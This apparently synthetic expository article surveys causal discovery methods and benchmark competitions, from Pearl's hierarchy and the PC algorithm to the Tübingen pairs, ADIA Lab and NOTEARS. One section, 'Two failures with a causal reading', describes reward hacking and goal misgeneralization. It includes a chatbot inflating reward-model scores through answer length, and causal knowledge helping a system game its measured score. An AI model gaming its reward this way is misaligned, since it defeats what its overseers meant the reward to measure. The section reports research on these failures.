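# Causal discovery benchmarks and what they show about causal reasoning in AI systems

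## Causal graphs, interventions and the scoring of causal discovery

Causal discovery is the task of working out what causes what from passive observations, experiments, or both. Researchers have built algorithms for it since about 1990. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) lists genomics, ecology, epidemiology, space physics, clinical medicine and neuroscience among the fields that use them. In recent years, researchers have also given the task to large language models and, by 2026, to agents built on them that choose and run their own experiments.

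A system can score well on a causal test by inferring the causes from the evidence it is given. It can also do so by recalling the answer from its training text, exploiting an accident in how the test's designers generated the data, or guessing in a way that the scoring rule happens to favor. Telling these apart requires knowing how much an ideal reasoner could infer from the evidence and exactly what the score counts. The distinction also matters for AI safety, because two well-known ways in which trained systems go wrong resemble mistakes about causes.

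### Structural causal models and Pearl's three levels

A causal graph, or DAG (directed acyclic graph), is a diagram of variables and arrows without loops, in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B. The graph records only which variables depend on which. A structural causal model (SCM) adds an equation for each variable, which computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines an SCM by four parts: background variables whose values come from outside the model, variables inside the model, a function for each variable inside the model, and a probability distribution over the background variables. An SCM generates one row of data by drawing values for the background variables and running the functions in causal order.

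An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. X then no longer depends on its usual causes, so anything else that changes when the experimenter changes x must do so because of X. A randomized trial physically removes the influence of X's usual causes in the same way, but sets X by a coin toss instead of fixing it at a constant.

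The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) uses shopping as an example of association. Shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy dental floss, and how much more likely can be calculated from sales records. Intervention questions are about what would happen if, for example, the shop doubled a product's price. Old sales records are not enough to answer them, because earlier prices changed for reasons that may also have affected sales. Counterfactual questions are about how a particular past case would have gone if someone had acted differently.

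Questions at the three levels can have sharply different answers for the same situation. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which a quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients have hypertension, and doctors mostly give a drug to patients who have it. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. In the records, 74% of treated patients and 32% of untreated patients survive, which makes the drug look excellent. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if no one did, 40% would. Resistance is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. At the counterfactual level, only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while about 90% of the untreated survivors would have died with it, so the doctors had chosen rather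 well whom to treat. No trial can measure these last two percentages directly, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it.

Bareinboim and colleagues also proved that this kind of gap is typical. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that for almost every SCM, complete knowledge of one level leaves facts at the level above undetermined. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. More data of the same kind does not close the gap. Pearl concluded in 2018 that the machine-learning systems of the day, which fitted functions to data, were confined to association regardless of their size or sophistication. This argument applies to a learner that has only passive records. It applies less strictly to a language model, because its training text contains many reports of what happened when people intervened.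 Assumptions can also make it possible to infer facts at one level from data at a lower one, and most of causal discovery consists of choosing those assumptions.

### What observation can and cannot separate

Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. In the chain X → Y → Z, Y = 0.8X + noise and Z = 0.8Y + noise. In the fork X ← Y → Z, X = 0.8Y + noise and Z = 0.8Y + noise. In both graphs, the correlation is 0.8 between X and Y, 0.8 between Y and Z, and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between X and Z. If the noise is Gaussian, these numbers fix the whole joint distribution, so even a million rows from each graph would be statistically indistinguishable. In both, the average Z among cases where X happens to equal 1 is 0.64.

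If an intervention sets X to 1, the mean of Y in the chain rises to 0.8 and the mean of Z to 0.64. In the fork, the intervention cuts the arrow from Y into X, so the means of Y and Z do not change. Similarly, a barometer's reading predicts a storm because air pressure affects both, but moving the needle by hand does not change the weather.

In the collider X → Y ← Z, by contrast, Y is a common effect of X and Z, and selecting or conditioning on Y makes X and Z correlate. The coefficients have to be smaller than before, because two independent causes at 0.8 would by themselves give Y a variance of 1.28, so both are 0.6 here. X and Z are uncorrelated overall, but among cases with the same value of Y their correlation is −0.56. If Y is high although X is low, Z is probably high.

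| Graph | Correlation of X and Z | The same with Y held fixed | Shift in the mean of Z under do(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain X → Y → Z | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Fork X ← Y → Z | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed chain X ← Y ← Z | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Collider X → Y ← Z (coefficients 0.6) | 0 | −0.56 | 0 |

Observation alone can therefore identify the collider but cannot distinguish among the other three graphs. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, showed why and gave the general rule. By Bayes' law, P(x)P(y|x) equals P(y)P(x|y), so the probabilities that define the fork can be computed from those that define the chain, and vice versa. No such conversion exists for the collider. In general, two causal graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked. Equivalent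 graphs imply the same conditional independences, so independence tests on observational data cannot tell them apart. A set of such graphs is called a Markov equivalence class. Researchers usually draw the class as one partly directed graph, with an arrowhead where all members agree and a plain line where they differ.

This limits what a system can infer from observations alone. If it is given only the correlations in the first row of the table and answers "chain", it has guessed or used something other than the data. One well-chosen experiment can distinguish the three graphs. When the experimenter sets Y, only Z responds in the chain, only X responds in the reversed chain, and both respond in the fork. Setting X would not distinguish the fork from the reversed chain, because X has no effect on Y or Z in either graph.

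Identifying even the equivalence class requires assumptions, one of which is causal sufficiency, meaning that there are no hidden common causes. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models in which treatment and recovery are statistically independent. The treatment has no effect in the first model, while in the second its benefit is hidden by background factors that influence both who receives treatment and who recovers. In that second model, treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters. Glymour and colleagues describe an algorithm, FCI, that allows for hidden common causes and can sometimes detect them, though its output leaves more arrowheads undetermined.

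Another assumption is faithfulness, which rules out independences that arise by accidental cancellation. Suppose X raises Z by 0.64 through Y and also lowers it by 0.64 directly. X and Z then show no correlation. An algorithm that treats them as independent will drop the arrow from X to Z and mistake Y for a collider, reversing the arrow from Y to Z. Verma and Pearl cite the standard defense that exact cancellations have probability zero under reasonable conditions. Near-cancellations are still a problem, because a small sample cannot distinguish a weak dependence from none. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), which tests agents that run experiments in simulated worlds, discards every generated world in which a relevant partial correlation falls below 0.1. This keeps the test fair to the algorithms but makes it easier than working with real data, which is not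 filtered this way.

Some methods can distinguish between graphs in the same equivalence class by restricting the functions or the noise. For instance, if the equations are linear and the noise is non-Gaussian, the noise is independent of the supposed cause only when the supposed cause is the real one. This approach fails in the linear Gaussian example above.

### The PC algorithm on four variables

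PC is one of the oldest discovery algorithms and still the usual baseline. Glymour and colleagues illustrate it on a graph with three arrows: X → Z, Y → Z and Z → W. The algorithm takes only data on the four variables as input and proceeds as follows.

1. It links every pair of variables with a plain line, which gives six links.
2. It tests each pair for independence. X and Y are independent, so it deletes their link.
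3. It tests the remaining pairs again, holding one neighboring variable fixed. X and W become independent once Z is fixed, and so do Y and W. Those two links go, which leaves X–Z, Y–Z and Z–W.
4. It repeats the tests with two neighbors fixed, then three, for as long as there are enough neighbors. Here it finds nothing more to delete.
5. It looks for unlinked pairs with a shared neighbor. X and Y share Z, and they were independent without Z being held fixed. In a chain or a fork they would have correlated until then, so Z must be a collider, and the algorithm draws X → Z ← Y.
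6. It fills in the arrowheads that the rest of the graph forces. An arrow from W into Z would make Z a collider between X and W, and step 3 excludes that, because X and W became independent only with Z fixed. Hence Z → W.

The algorithm finds all three arrows without experiments because this graph is the only member of its equivalence class. If Y is removed, the algorithm returns the remaining chain X → Z → W as two undirected edges. The difficulty of a discovery problem therefore depends heavily on which graph the benchmark's designer chose, and two benchmarks with the same number of variables may differ greatly in how much the system must work out by intervention.

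Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, restate the theorem that PC outputs the equivalence class of the true causal graph if the distribution is faithful to that graph, there are no unmeasured common causes, and the algorithm has perfect information about conditional independence. With real data, each independence test can err, and errors spread because a wrongly deleted link changes which variables later tests hold fixed. The result may then depend on the order of the columns in the data file. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on the activity of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast samples under 25 random column orders. Each run produced roughly 5,000 links. About 1,500 links appeared under every ordering, and about 2,000 appeared under no more than half. When they used the graphs to rank gene pairs by estimated causal effect and compared the rankings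 with gene-knockout experiments, some orderings did well and others were indistinguishable from guessing. They proposed variants of the algorithm that remove the dependence on order. Even with these variants, *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery* (2024) notes that faulty tests can give one link two incompatible directions or produce a loop, so that the output is not a valid equivalence class.

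### Scoring a proposed graph

Suppose a system is given the same four variables and submits X → Z, Y → Z and W → Z. It has recovered two of the three true arrows and reversed the other. Its precision, the share of submitted arrows that are correct, is 2/3. Its recall, the share of true arrows that it found, is also 2/3. Directed F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is 0.67. Structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of missing, extra and reversed arrows, which is 1 here. Lower SHD is better.

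Papers differ on whether a reversed arrow adds one or two to the structural Hamming distance (SHD). *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (2011) and Deb and colleagues count it as one. *Latent-Space Causal Discovery from Indirect Neuroimaging Observations* (2026) counts it as two, on the grounds that a reversal does more damage to the causal interpretation. SHD figures from different papers can be compared only after checking how each paper counts reversals.

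Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, raise a deeper objection to structural Hamming distance (SHD), which is that it does not measure how well a graph predicts the effects of interventions, the purpose for which people want causal graphs. SID counts the ordered pairs of variables for which the proposed graph gives a wrong prediction of how setting the first variable affects the second. The analyst computes each effect in the standard way, by adjusting for the first variable's direct causes in the proposed graph. In their five-variable example, a graph with one extra arrow and a graph with one reversed arrow both have an SHD of 1, but the first gives no wrong predictions and the second gives eight.

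The same calculation on the four-variable graph, which has twelve ordered pairs, gives this:

| Single mistake in the submitted graph | Directed F1 | SHD | Wrong intervention predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z → W reversed | 0.67 | 1 | 4 |
| Z → W left out | 0.80 | 1 | 3 |
| X → W added | 0.86 | 1 | 0 |

The added arrow is harmless because adjusting for one unnecessary cause still gives the right answer, provided there is plenty of data. But Peters and Bühlmann prove that SID gives a perfect score of zero to any graph that contains all the true arrows, however many false ones it also has. A system could therefore score perfectly by drawing an arrow between every pair of variables, as long as it got the causal order right.

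Directed F1 against the full graph has a different flaw, which matters more for interpreting benchmark results. It penalizes a method for leaving out links or directions that the evidence doesn't establish. In the observation-only part of their benchmark, Deb and colleagues gave PC between 15 and 50 rows of data per problem. Its directed precision was 82.6%, but it missed most links or left them undirected, so its recall was only 10.0% and its directed F1 averaged 13.6%. Random graphs generated from the number of variables alone averaged 23.6%. SHD ranks PC ahead, with 6.25 errors against 8.18 for the random graphs.

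The random score is that high because the true graphs are dense. On the five-variable levels, six of the ten possible pairs have an arrow, so a random guess with many arrows will get some right. Deb and colleagues lowered the random score to 16.9% by using sparser graphs. A directed F1 in the low twenties on the original problems is therefore no evidence of causal discovery. Precision and recall, reported separately and next to the random baseline, are more informative than F1 alone.

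### Two failures with a causal reading

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI system competently pursues a goal in new situations that matched the intended goal only in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end.

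Reward hacking is scoring well on the measured reward while failing at what the designers wanted that reward to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward.

The coin agent learned the wrong lesson from a correct reward, while a reward hacker exploits a faulty one. Usage of these terms varies slightly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) applies the term "goal misgeneralization" only if the system is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, which separates a wrong goal from incompetence. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for what happens during training and "specification gaming" for a deployed model that exploits flaws in its task.

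The coin game's level design put the coin and the right-hand wall in the same place, so in causal terms, moving right correlated perfectly with reward without causing it. Moving the coin was an intervention that broke the correlation. According to Langosco and colleagues, the failure requires such a proxy, one that correlates with the intended objective in training but can be separated from it later. Other researchers use the term causal confusion for a learner's reliance on a feature that correlates with the right action or reward but does not cause it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the coin game in these terms, and *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) likewise treats goal misgeneralization as a mistake about which features cause the reward.

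*Correlated Proxies* (2024) shows how optimization can lead to reward hacking. A proxy may correlate with the true reward while the system behaves in its ordinary way, but optimizing the proxy can destroy that correlation. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) draws a causal graph for a reward model, the network that learns to predict human ratings of a chatbot's answers. One arrow runs to the predicted reward from the answer's relevant content, and another, unwanted arrow runs to it from features such as length. A chatbot trained against that model can therefore raise its score by intervening on length, that is, by writing longer answers.

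Better causal discovery would not necessarily cure either failure. If the coin and the wall always appear together in training, "the coin brings the reward" and "the wall brings the reward" fit the data equally well, and even a flawless learner would have the same problem as an analyst choosing between the chain and the fork. Langosco and colleagues also distinguish an agent's capabilities, which roughly amount to understanding how its environment works, from its goals, which correspond to the reward function. An agent could have an accurate causal graph of the whole game and still head for the wall. A better graph might even help a reward hacker, since knowing what causes the measured score is most of what it needs to raise that score in an unintended way.

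## Competitions with withheld answers, from 2007 onwards

The researcher who designs a causal discovery algorithm usually also chooses the data to test it on. In 2007 the machine-learning researcher Isabelle Guyon and her colleagues set up the Causality Workbench to separate the two jobs. Guyon's *Causality workbench* describes a web platform with a repository of data sets and a virtual laboratory for experiments on artificial systems. The platform's first three challenges drew several hundred participants, none of whom saw the answers in advance.

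### Predicting after a manipulation

The first competition, the Causation and Prediction Challenge, ran from December 2007 to the end of April 2008. Entrants received training data in which every variable took its natural value, and had to predict a yes-or-no target in test data where an outside agent had set some of the other variables. They did not submit a graph. Guyon, Aliferis and colleagues (2008), in *Design and Analysis of the Causation and Prediction Challenge*, give the example of lung cancer, which both smoking and coughing predict. Stopping people from smoking may prevent the disease, but giving them cough medicine will not.

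The organizers' practice data put numbers on this. *LUCAS and LUCAP* sets out an invented network of twelve variables with all its probabilities, in which smoking causes cancer and cancer causes coughing. Those probabilities imply the following shares of people with cancer:

| Groups compared | In natural data | After an outside agent sets the variable |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers / non-smokers | 86% / 33% | 86% / 33% |
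| Coughers / non-coughers | 89% / 39% | 74% / 74% |

In natural data the two variables are about equally useful for prediction, so prediction alone gives no reason to prefer one. In *Causality challenge*, her call for entries, Guyon (2008) therefore expected that entrants would need to know the causal relations, though she also invited other approaches.

There were four data sets, each with one natural test set and two manipulated ones. REGED and MARTI were simulated gene-expression data, so the organizers knew the causal graph and could manipulate any variable. SIDO (molecules screened against HIV) and CINA (census records) were real data whose graphs nobody knew, so the organizers added artificial variables, called probes, computed from the real ones plus noise. A probe cannot cause the target, so an entrant who relied on probes lost accuracy once the organizers manipulated them all. This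 test was limited because the organizers did not manipulate the real variables, so a real consequence of the target still predicted it.

The organizers ranked entrants by their average AUC over the three test sets. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The organizers also scored how well each entrant's chosen variables matched the relevant ones, but this did not affect the ranking.

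Chang and Lin (2008), in *Feature Ranking Using Linear SVM*, entered without a causal method. They fitted a linear classifier, ranked the variables by the size of their weights, and used the same model for all three test sets, ignoring the organizers' information about which variables had been manipulated. They came first on REGED and CINA, second on SIDO and third on MARTI, ahead of some entrants who used elaborate causal methods.

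| Data set | Variables | Chang and Lin, natural test | Chang and Lin, second manipulated test | Best entry, same test | Estimated ceiling, same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REGED | 999 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| SIDO | 4,932 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| CINA | 132 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| MARTI | 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Other entrants tried to recover causal structure. Brown and Tsamardinos (2008), in *A Strategy for Making Predictions Under Manipulation*, oriented the arrows and then selected the variables that would still matter after the manipulation. Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2008), in *Partial orientation and local structural learning of causal networks for prediction*, mapped only the neighborhood of the target. Cawley (2008), in *Causal & Non-Causal Feature Selection for Ridge Regression*, made the most direct comparison, using causal and non-causal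 variable selection with the same simple classifier on every data set. Causal selection did not significantly improve accuracy, and neither kind clearly beat using all the variables.

So recovering structure gave entrants no advantage, at least in this contest, partly because of the rules. A third of each average came from the natural test set, where causal knowledge is of almost no use. The organizers also let entrants submit predictions from nested lists of variables and counted only the list that did best on the test data. On CINA's second manipulated test, Chang and Lin's best list held their top four variables out of 132. Their classifier scored 0.82 with those four and 0.61 with all 132.

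The last column of the table suggests another reason. The organizers estimated the ceiling using causal knowledge that entrants did not have. The best entries practically reached it on the natural test sets but fell short by 0.03 to 0.10 on the second manipulated tests. So causal knowledge would have helped, but the methods of 2008 could not extract enough of it from the data. Chang and Lin pointed out that their ranking mixed causes with effects and gave no information about the causal relations.

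### Eight pairs at the Pot-Luck challenge

In the Workbench's second challenge, in late 2008, researchers could submit problems as well as solutions. The proceedings, *Causality* (Guyon, Janzing and Schölkopf), contain entries on cell signaling, plant hormones and industrial process control. *Distinguishing between cause and effect* (Mooij and Janzing) presented the smallest problem, which remained in use the longest. Entrants received eight data sets of two variables each and had to decide which variable was the cause. Four pairs came from 349 German weather stations (altitude and temperature, for instance), three from measurements of abalone, a sea snail, and one from US data on age and wages.

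The six entries got 2, 8, 5, 3, 5 and 5 pairs right. Kun Zhang and Aapo Hyvärinen won with all eight. Random guessing would get them all right only about once in 256 attempts, but the pairs were far from independent. Altitude is the cause in three of them and age in four, so a rule that picked up on some quirk in how altitudes and ages are distributed could get seven right. One group noticed the repeated variables and used them to apply conventional methods, which need more than two variables. Mooij and Janzing accepted the entry and called the overlap a weakness of their task.

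### How additive noise gives the direction away

X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent, so PC would return an undirected edge. Assuming that some equation with independent noise generated the data does not settle the direction either. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, show that an analyst can write practically any two-variable distribution both as Y = f(X, noise) and as X = g(Y, noise). The analyst can tell the two directions apart only by restricting the equations. An additive noise model does this by requiring Y = f(X) + noise, with the noise independent of X.

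Suppose X takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and Y = X² + noise, where the noise is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability.

1. Predict Y from X. The best prediction is X², and the error is 0.5 or −0.5 whatever X was. The error is independent of X, as the model requires.
2. Predict X from Y. At every value of Y, positive and negative values of X are equally common, so the best prediction is always 0 and the error is X itself. When Y is 4.5 the error is 2 or −2. When Y is −0.5 the error is exactly 0. The error depends on Y.

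An additive noise model fits only from X to Y, so the method outputs X → Y. On real data, the analyst fits a flexible curve in each direction, measures how strongly the errors depend on the input, and picks the direction with less dependence.

The trick fails for a linear relation with Gaussian noise. In the Gaussian chain of the previous section, Y = 0.8X + noise, but the same data also satisfy X = 0.8Y + noise. In both equations the noise has variance 0.36 and is independent of the input, so the two fits don't show which variable is the cause. If the relation is close to linear and the noise close to Gaussian, the difference between the fits is too small to find in a modest sample.

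Even when the method picks a direction, the answer can be wrong. Y could cause X and still produce data that fit an additive noise model from X to Y, but this would take a special match between the distribution of Y and the mechanism. Mooij and colleagues call the principle behind the method an empirical assumption, a version of Occam's razor. They also assume that there is no confounder, feedback or selection effect. Real data can violate additivity as well. When Mooij and Janzing tested additive noise on shell length and age, the statistical test rejected both directions, with p-values around 10⁻⁷⁰ and 10⁻²³. The method chose the direction with the higher p-value, which was correct, and it got six of the eight pairs right overall. Zhang and Hyvärinen's winning method allowed for an additional distortion of the effect after the noise is added.

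### From eight pairs to a hundred

The eight pairs grew into the Tübingen collection, and scores fell as it grew. The method in *Score-based Causal Learning in Additive Noise Models* (2013) got seven of the original eight pairs right but only 66% of the 81 then available. By 2014 Mooij and colleagues had 100 pairs from 37 data sets. They gave less weight to pairs from the same source, so the six weather-station pairs together counted as one. The original additive noise method scored 63% on this collection, plus or minus 10 points. The better additive noise methods scored between 63% and 85% on the group's simulated pairs and on slightly perturbed versions of the real ones.

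Mooij and colleagues could not establish that 63% accuracy was better than guessing. They had compared 37 methods, and with so many attempts one will do well by luck. They estimated that an accuracy of 65% would have needed about 120 independent pairs to be significant, but the collection was equivalent to 37.

The results for a competing family of methods give more reason for caution. Researchers had reported accuracies near 80% on an earlier version of the collection, but these dropped on the larger one. One of the family's best variants in 2014 simply rescaled both variables to the same range and labelled as the cause whichever was more spread out within it. This beat chance on the real pairs but did roughly no better than chance on simulated ones. Many causes in the collection, such as age or the hour of the day, tend to fill their range fairly evenly, so the rule may have worked because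 of which variables people choose to measure.

Later methods score higher. *Cause-Effect Inference in Location-Scale Noise Models* (2023) reports 82% on 99 pairs with a model that lets the size of the noise vary with the cause. The gain is plausible because additive noise is an unrealistic assumption for many of these variables. However, the answers to these pairs had been public for years, so the result is a different kind of evidence from the eight out of eight that Zhang and Hyvärinen scored without access to the answers.

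### Learning the direction from labeled examples

In 2013 ChaLearn, an organization that runs machine-learning challenges, posted a much larger pairs problem on the competition site Kaggle. The organizers wrote in their announcement for the NIPS 2013 workshop that they hoped for methods that could eventually tell apart the members of an equivalence class.

This time entrants received 16,199 pairs with answers. Each pair belonged to one of four classes: X causes Y, Y causes X, a common cause links them, or they are independent. Entrants had to give each test pair a number, high for X → Y, low for Y → X and near zero otherwise. The score averaged two AUCs, one for each direction. In *Discriminant Learning Machines*, Kalainathan, Goudet and colleagues credit the challenge with being the first to treat causal direction as something to learn from examples.

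The winner and runner-up both scored 0.82. According to *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference* (2015), the winning entry used several dozen hand-crafted features and took thirty minutes to run, while the paper's own more automatic method scored 0.74 in a minute and a half. Fonollosa (2016) explains in *Conditional distribution variability measures for causality detection* that the runner-up's entry measured how much the distribution of one variable changes as the other varies, and combined the result with standard statistics.

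This measure is related to the additive noise idea. If X causes Y with additive noise, the distribution of Y at a given X shifts as X changes but keeps its shape, while the distribution of X at a given Y usually changes shape. The classifier did not depend on this assumption, because it could learn from the labels how much weight to give the pattern. It could also learn any other regularity that separated causes from effects in this set of pairs, including ones with no causal rationale. Because the test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, the leaderboard rewarded both kinds of regularity equally. A score of 0.82 therefore shows that the causal direction leaves a detectable trace in pairs like these, but it gives little assurance about pairs that someone else collects.

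Supervision did allow the method to handle hidden common causes, which additive noise models assume are absent. *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference* reports a second classifier that distinguished direct causation from a hidden common cause with 80% accuracy.

### Gene networks and climate series

Biologists started their own series of competitions at about the same time as the Workbench, called DREAM (Dialogue for Reverse Engineering Assessments and Methods), in which entrants reconstruct networks inside cells. In the fifth round, in 2010, they had to infer which proteins regulate which genes from measurements of gene activity. Pooling the rankings from all the methods gave more reliable results than relying on any one method. The organizers then ran laboratory tests on 53 links that the pooled ranking proposed for the bacterium *E. coli* and that nobody had observed before,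 and found support for 23 of them.

In a later round, HPN-DREAM, entrants inferred networks of signaling proteins in cancer cells, and the organizers graded more than 2,000 networks across 32 combinations of cell line and stimulus. Entrants saw how protein levels responded to several drugs. The organizers held back the results for another drug, which blocks a protein called mTOR, and checked whether the proteins that responded to it were downstream of mTOR in each submitted network. Several methods did well. Entrants who built published biology into their networks generally did better. This is sensible in a laboratory, but it means that a high score reflects both discovery from the data and recall of known biology.

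The Causality 4 Climate competition, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2019, used simulated time series that imitated difficulties of climate data. Time order makes causal discovery easier in one respect, because a later value cannot cause an earlier one. A team from Copenhagen won 18 of the 34 categories with mostly linear regressions, although many of the systems were nonlinear. The team ranked possible links by the size of the regression coefficient and found that this often worked better than ranking by statistical significance. They also found that putting all variables on a common scale could make results worse, which is a problem because the unit used to record a temperature should carry no information about what causes it.

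### The ADIA Lab challenge

The largest of these competitions ran from August to October 2024. ADIA Lab, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, offered $100,000 in prizes, and about 1,900 people registered. CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab Causal Discovery Challenge* gives the rules and describes 47,000 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 rows and between three and ten variables. In each data set, a treatment X causes an outcome Y. Every other variable has one of eight roles: confounder, mediator (X affects it and it affects Y), collider, cause of X only, consequence of X only, cause of Y only, consequence of Y only, or no direct link to either. Entries were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the eight roles, so random guessing scores 12.5%.

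Classical algorithms based on independence tests scored about 40%, while the winner, Hicham Hallak, scored 76.7%. CrunchDAO's *Breaking New Ground in Causal Discovery* (2025) reports that he had a background in recommender systems and had never worked on causality. Hallak's *Adia Lab Causal Discovery Challenge* describes his entry, a neural network trained on 25,380 data sets with known graphs. For each ordered pair of variables, the program sorts the rows by the first variable and gives the network the resulting curve of the second, along with local regression coefficients that account for the other variables. The network then compares all the pairs with one another and assigns each variable a role.

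Independence tests alone cannot fully identify the smallest graphs, which contain X, Y and one other variable. If that variable is a confounder, a mediator or a collider, all three variables are linked to one another, and the three graphs are Markov equivalent. The chain, where the variable is a cause of X, is also equivalent to the fork, where it is a consequence of X. Even with unlimited data, a method that used only independences would have to guess within these groups and would average 62.5%. Larger graphs give such a method more information, but a good part of Hallak's score probably came from the shapes of the curves.

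A student's thesis project, *Causal Role Classification* (2026), supports this reading. Its rebuilt version of the winning network scored only 74.0%. Adding the errors from additive noise fits as an input raised accuracy by 1.5 points, and further changes brought it to 80.8% on the public leaderboard. A rival pipeline that reduced each data set to more than 300 summary numbers, including the outputs of PC and other classical algorithms, reached 72.6%.

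The comparison with the 40% baseline overstates the neural networks' advantage, though, because they had 25,380 solved examples from the same simulator and could learn what kinds of equation and noise it tended to use. The classical algorithms analyzed each data set without any solved examples. Someone with a single table of hospital records, and no similar data sets whose causal structure is known, is in the same position as the classical algorithms.

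### Blind scoring and common-sense answers

A competition shows how a whole field of methods performs, including the ones that fail. If only Zhang and Hyvärinen had published in 2008, the record for cause-effect pairs would have been eight out of eight, but the six entries averaged 4.7, and guessing would average 4. Similarly, a paper in favor of causal variable selection would have had little reason to include Chang and Lin's plain classifier, which was in the competition because anyone could enter. Competitions protect less well against such selective reporting when entrants can submit repeatedly. Chang and Lin made 60 submissions, and after each one the website showed them which quarter of the ranking it fell in.

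Withholding the answers doesn't help if they are wrong. The organizers could not run experiments for most of the Tübingen pairs, so they worked out the causal direction by imagining experiments. For altitude and temperature, they reasoned that carrying a thermometer up in a balloon would change its reading, but heating a town would not raise its altitude. They also considered latitude as a confounder, since Germany's mountains are in its warmer south, and concluded that it would push the correlation in the opposite direction from the one they saw.

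Few people would dispute that pair. Age and wages are harder to label, because nobody can set a person's age, and Mooij and Janzing concede that a younger worker may never earn what an older colleague earns now. The full collection also labels sunspots as a cause of global temperature, and the stock returns of Hang Seng Bank as a cause of those of HSBC. If such a label is wrong, or if a confounder produces most of the correlation, a method's correct answer is marked wrong, and further scoring on the same pairs will not reveal the error.

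Choosing pairs with obvious directions creates another problem when language models are tested, because a model may be able to infer the direction from the variable names without using the data. HPN-DREAM partly avoided both problems by grading networks against a drug experiment that entrants had not seen. Researchers have since done the same on a far larger scale by switching off genes in single cells.

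## Simulated data and the shortcuts it allows

People can use common sense to tell which of altitude and temperature affects the other, but they can't reliably identify every causal link among fifty variables. Real data sets with an agreed causal graph are rare, as Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024) point out in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*. Researchers therefore test discovery algorithms mostly on data they simulate. Each simulation starts from a known graph, so researchers can score the algorithms exactly and generate unlimited test problems. But they also have to choose the strength of every effect and the amount of noise, and an algorithm can exploit regularities in those choices.

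### The standard recipe

Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Draw a random graph. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, every possible arrow is equally likely. In a scale-free graph, a few hub variables have many of the arrows. The program puts the variables in an order and allows only forward arrows, which rules out loops, and then shuffles the variables.
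2. Choose a noise distribution for each variable, often Gaussian with variance 1.
3. Draw a random weight for each arrow. A popular choice is a number between 0.5 and 2, with a random sign.
4. Generate the rows, often 1,000 of them. Each variable equals the weighted sum of its direct causes plus its noise.

### NOTEARS and its successors

Just ten variables allow about four quintillion possible causal graphs. Older algorithms search them by changing one arrow at a time and checking for loops. *DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018) turned the search into a smooth optimization problem that standard numerical software can solve. The method, NOTEARS, takes about 50 lines of Python.

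NOTEARS works on a table W with a row and a column for each of the d variables, in which each entry is the weight of one possible arrow. It looks for the weights that best predict every variable from its direct causes, measured by squared error, with an optional penalty that keeps the number of arrows small. To exclude loops, it requires that

h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0.

W∘W is the table with every entry squared, so that positive and negative weights cannot cancel. The diagonal of its k-th power adds up all the routes of k arrows that return to where they started. The matrix exponential, exp, sums all these powers, counting longer routes less, and the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal. If there are no loops, the trace is d and h is 0. If two variables point at each other with weights of 1, h is 1.09. It falls to 0.26 when one of the weights shrinks to 0.5, and to 0 when that weight reaches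 0. The optimizer can therefore start from an empty graph, adjust all the weights together and gradually remove the loops. At the end, NOTEARS deletes any arrow with a weight below 0.3.

Zheng and colleagues tested NOTEARS on simulated graphs of 10 to 100 variables. It was about as good as a fast greedy search on sparse graphs and much better on dense ones, and its lead grew with the number of variables. They left PC out of the reported results because it did clearly worse than both. They also used one real data set, on 11 proteins and other molecules in human immune cells, for which biologists had agreed on a graph with 20 arrows. NOTEARS and the greedy search both had a structural Hamming distance (SHD) of 22, which is worse than the 20 that an empty graph would have scored.

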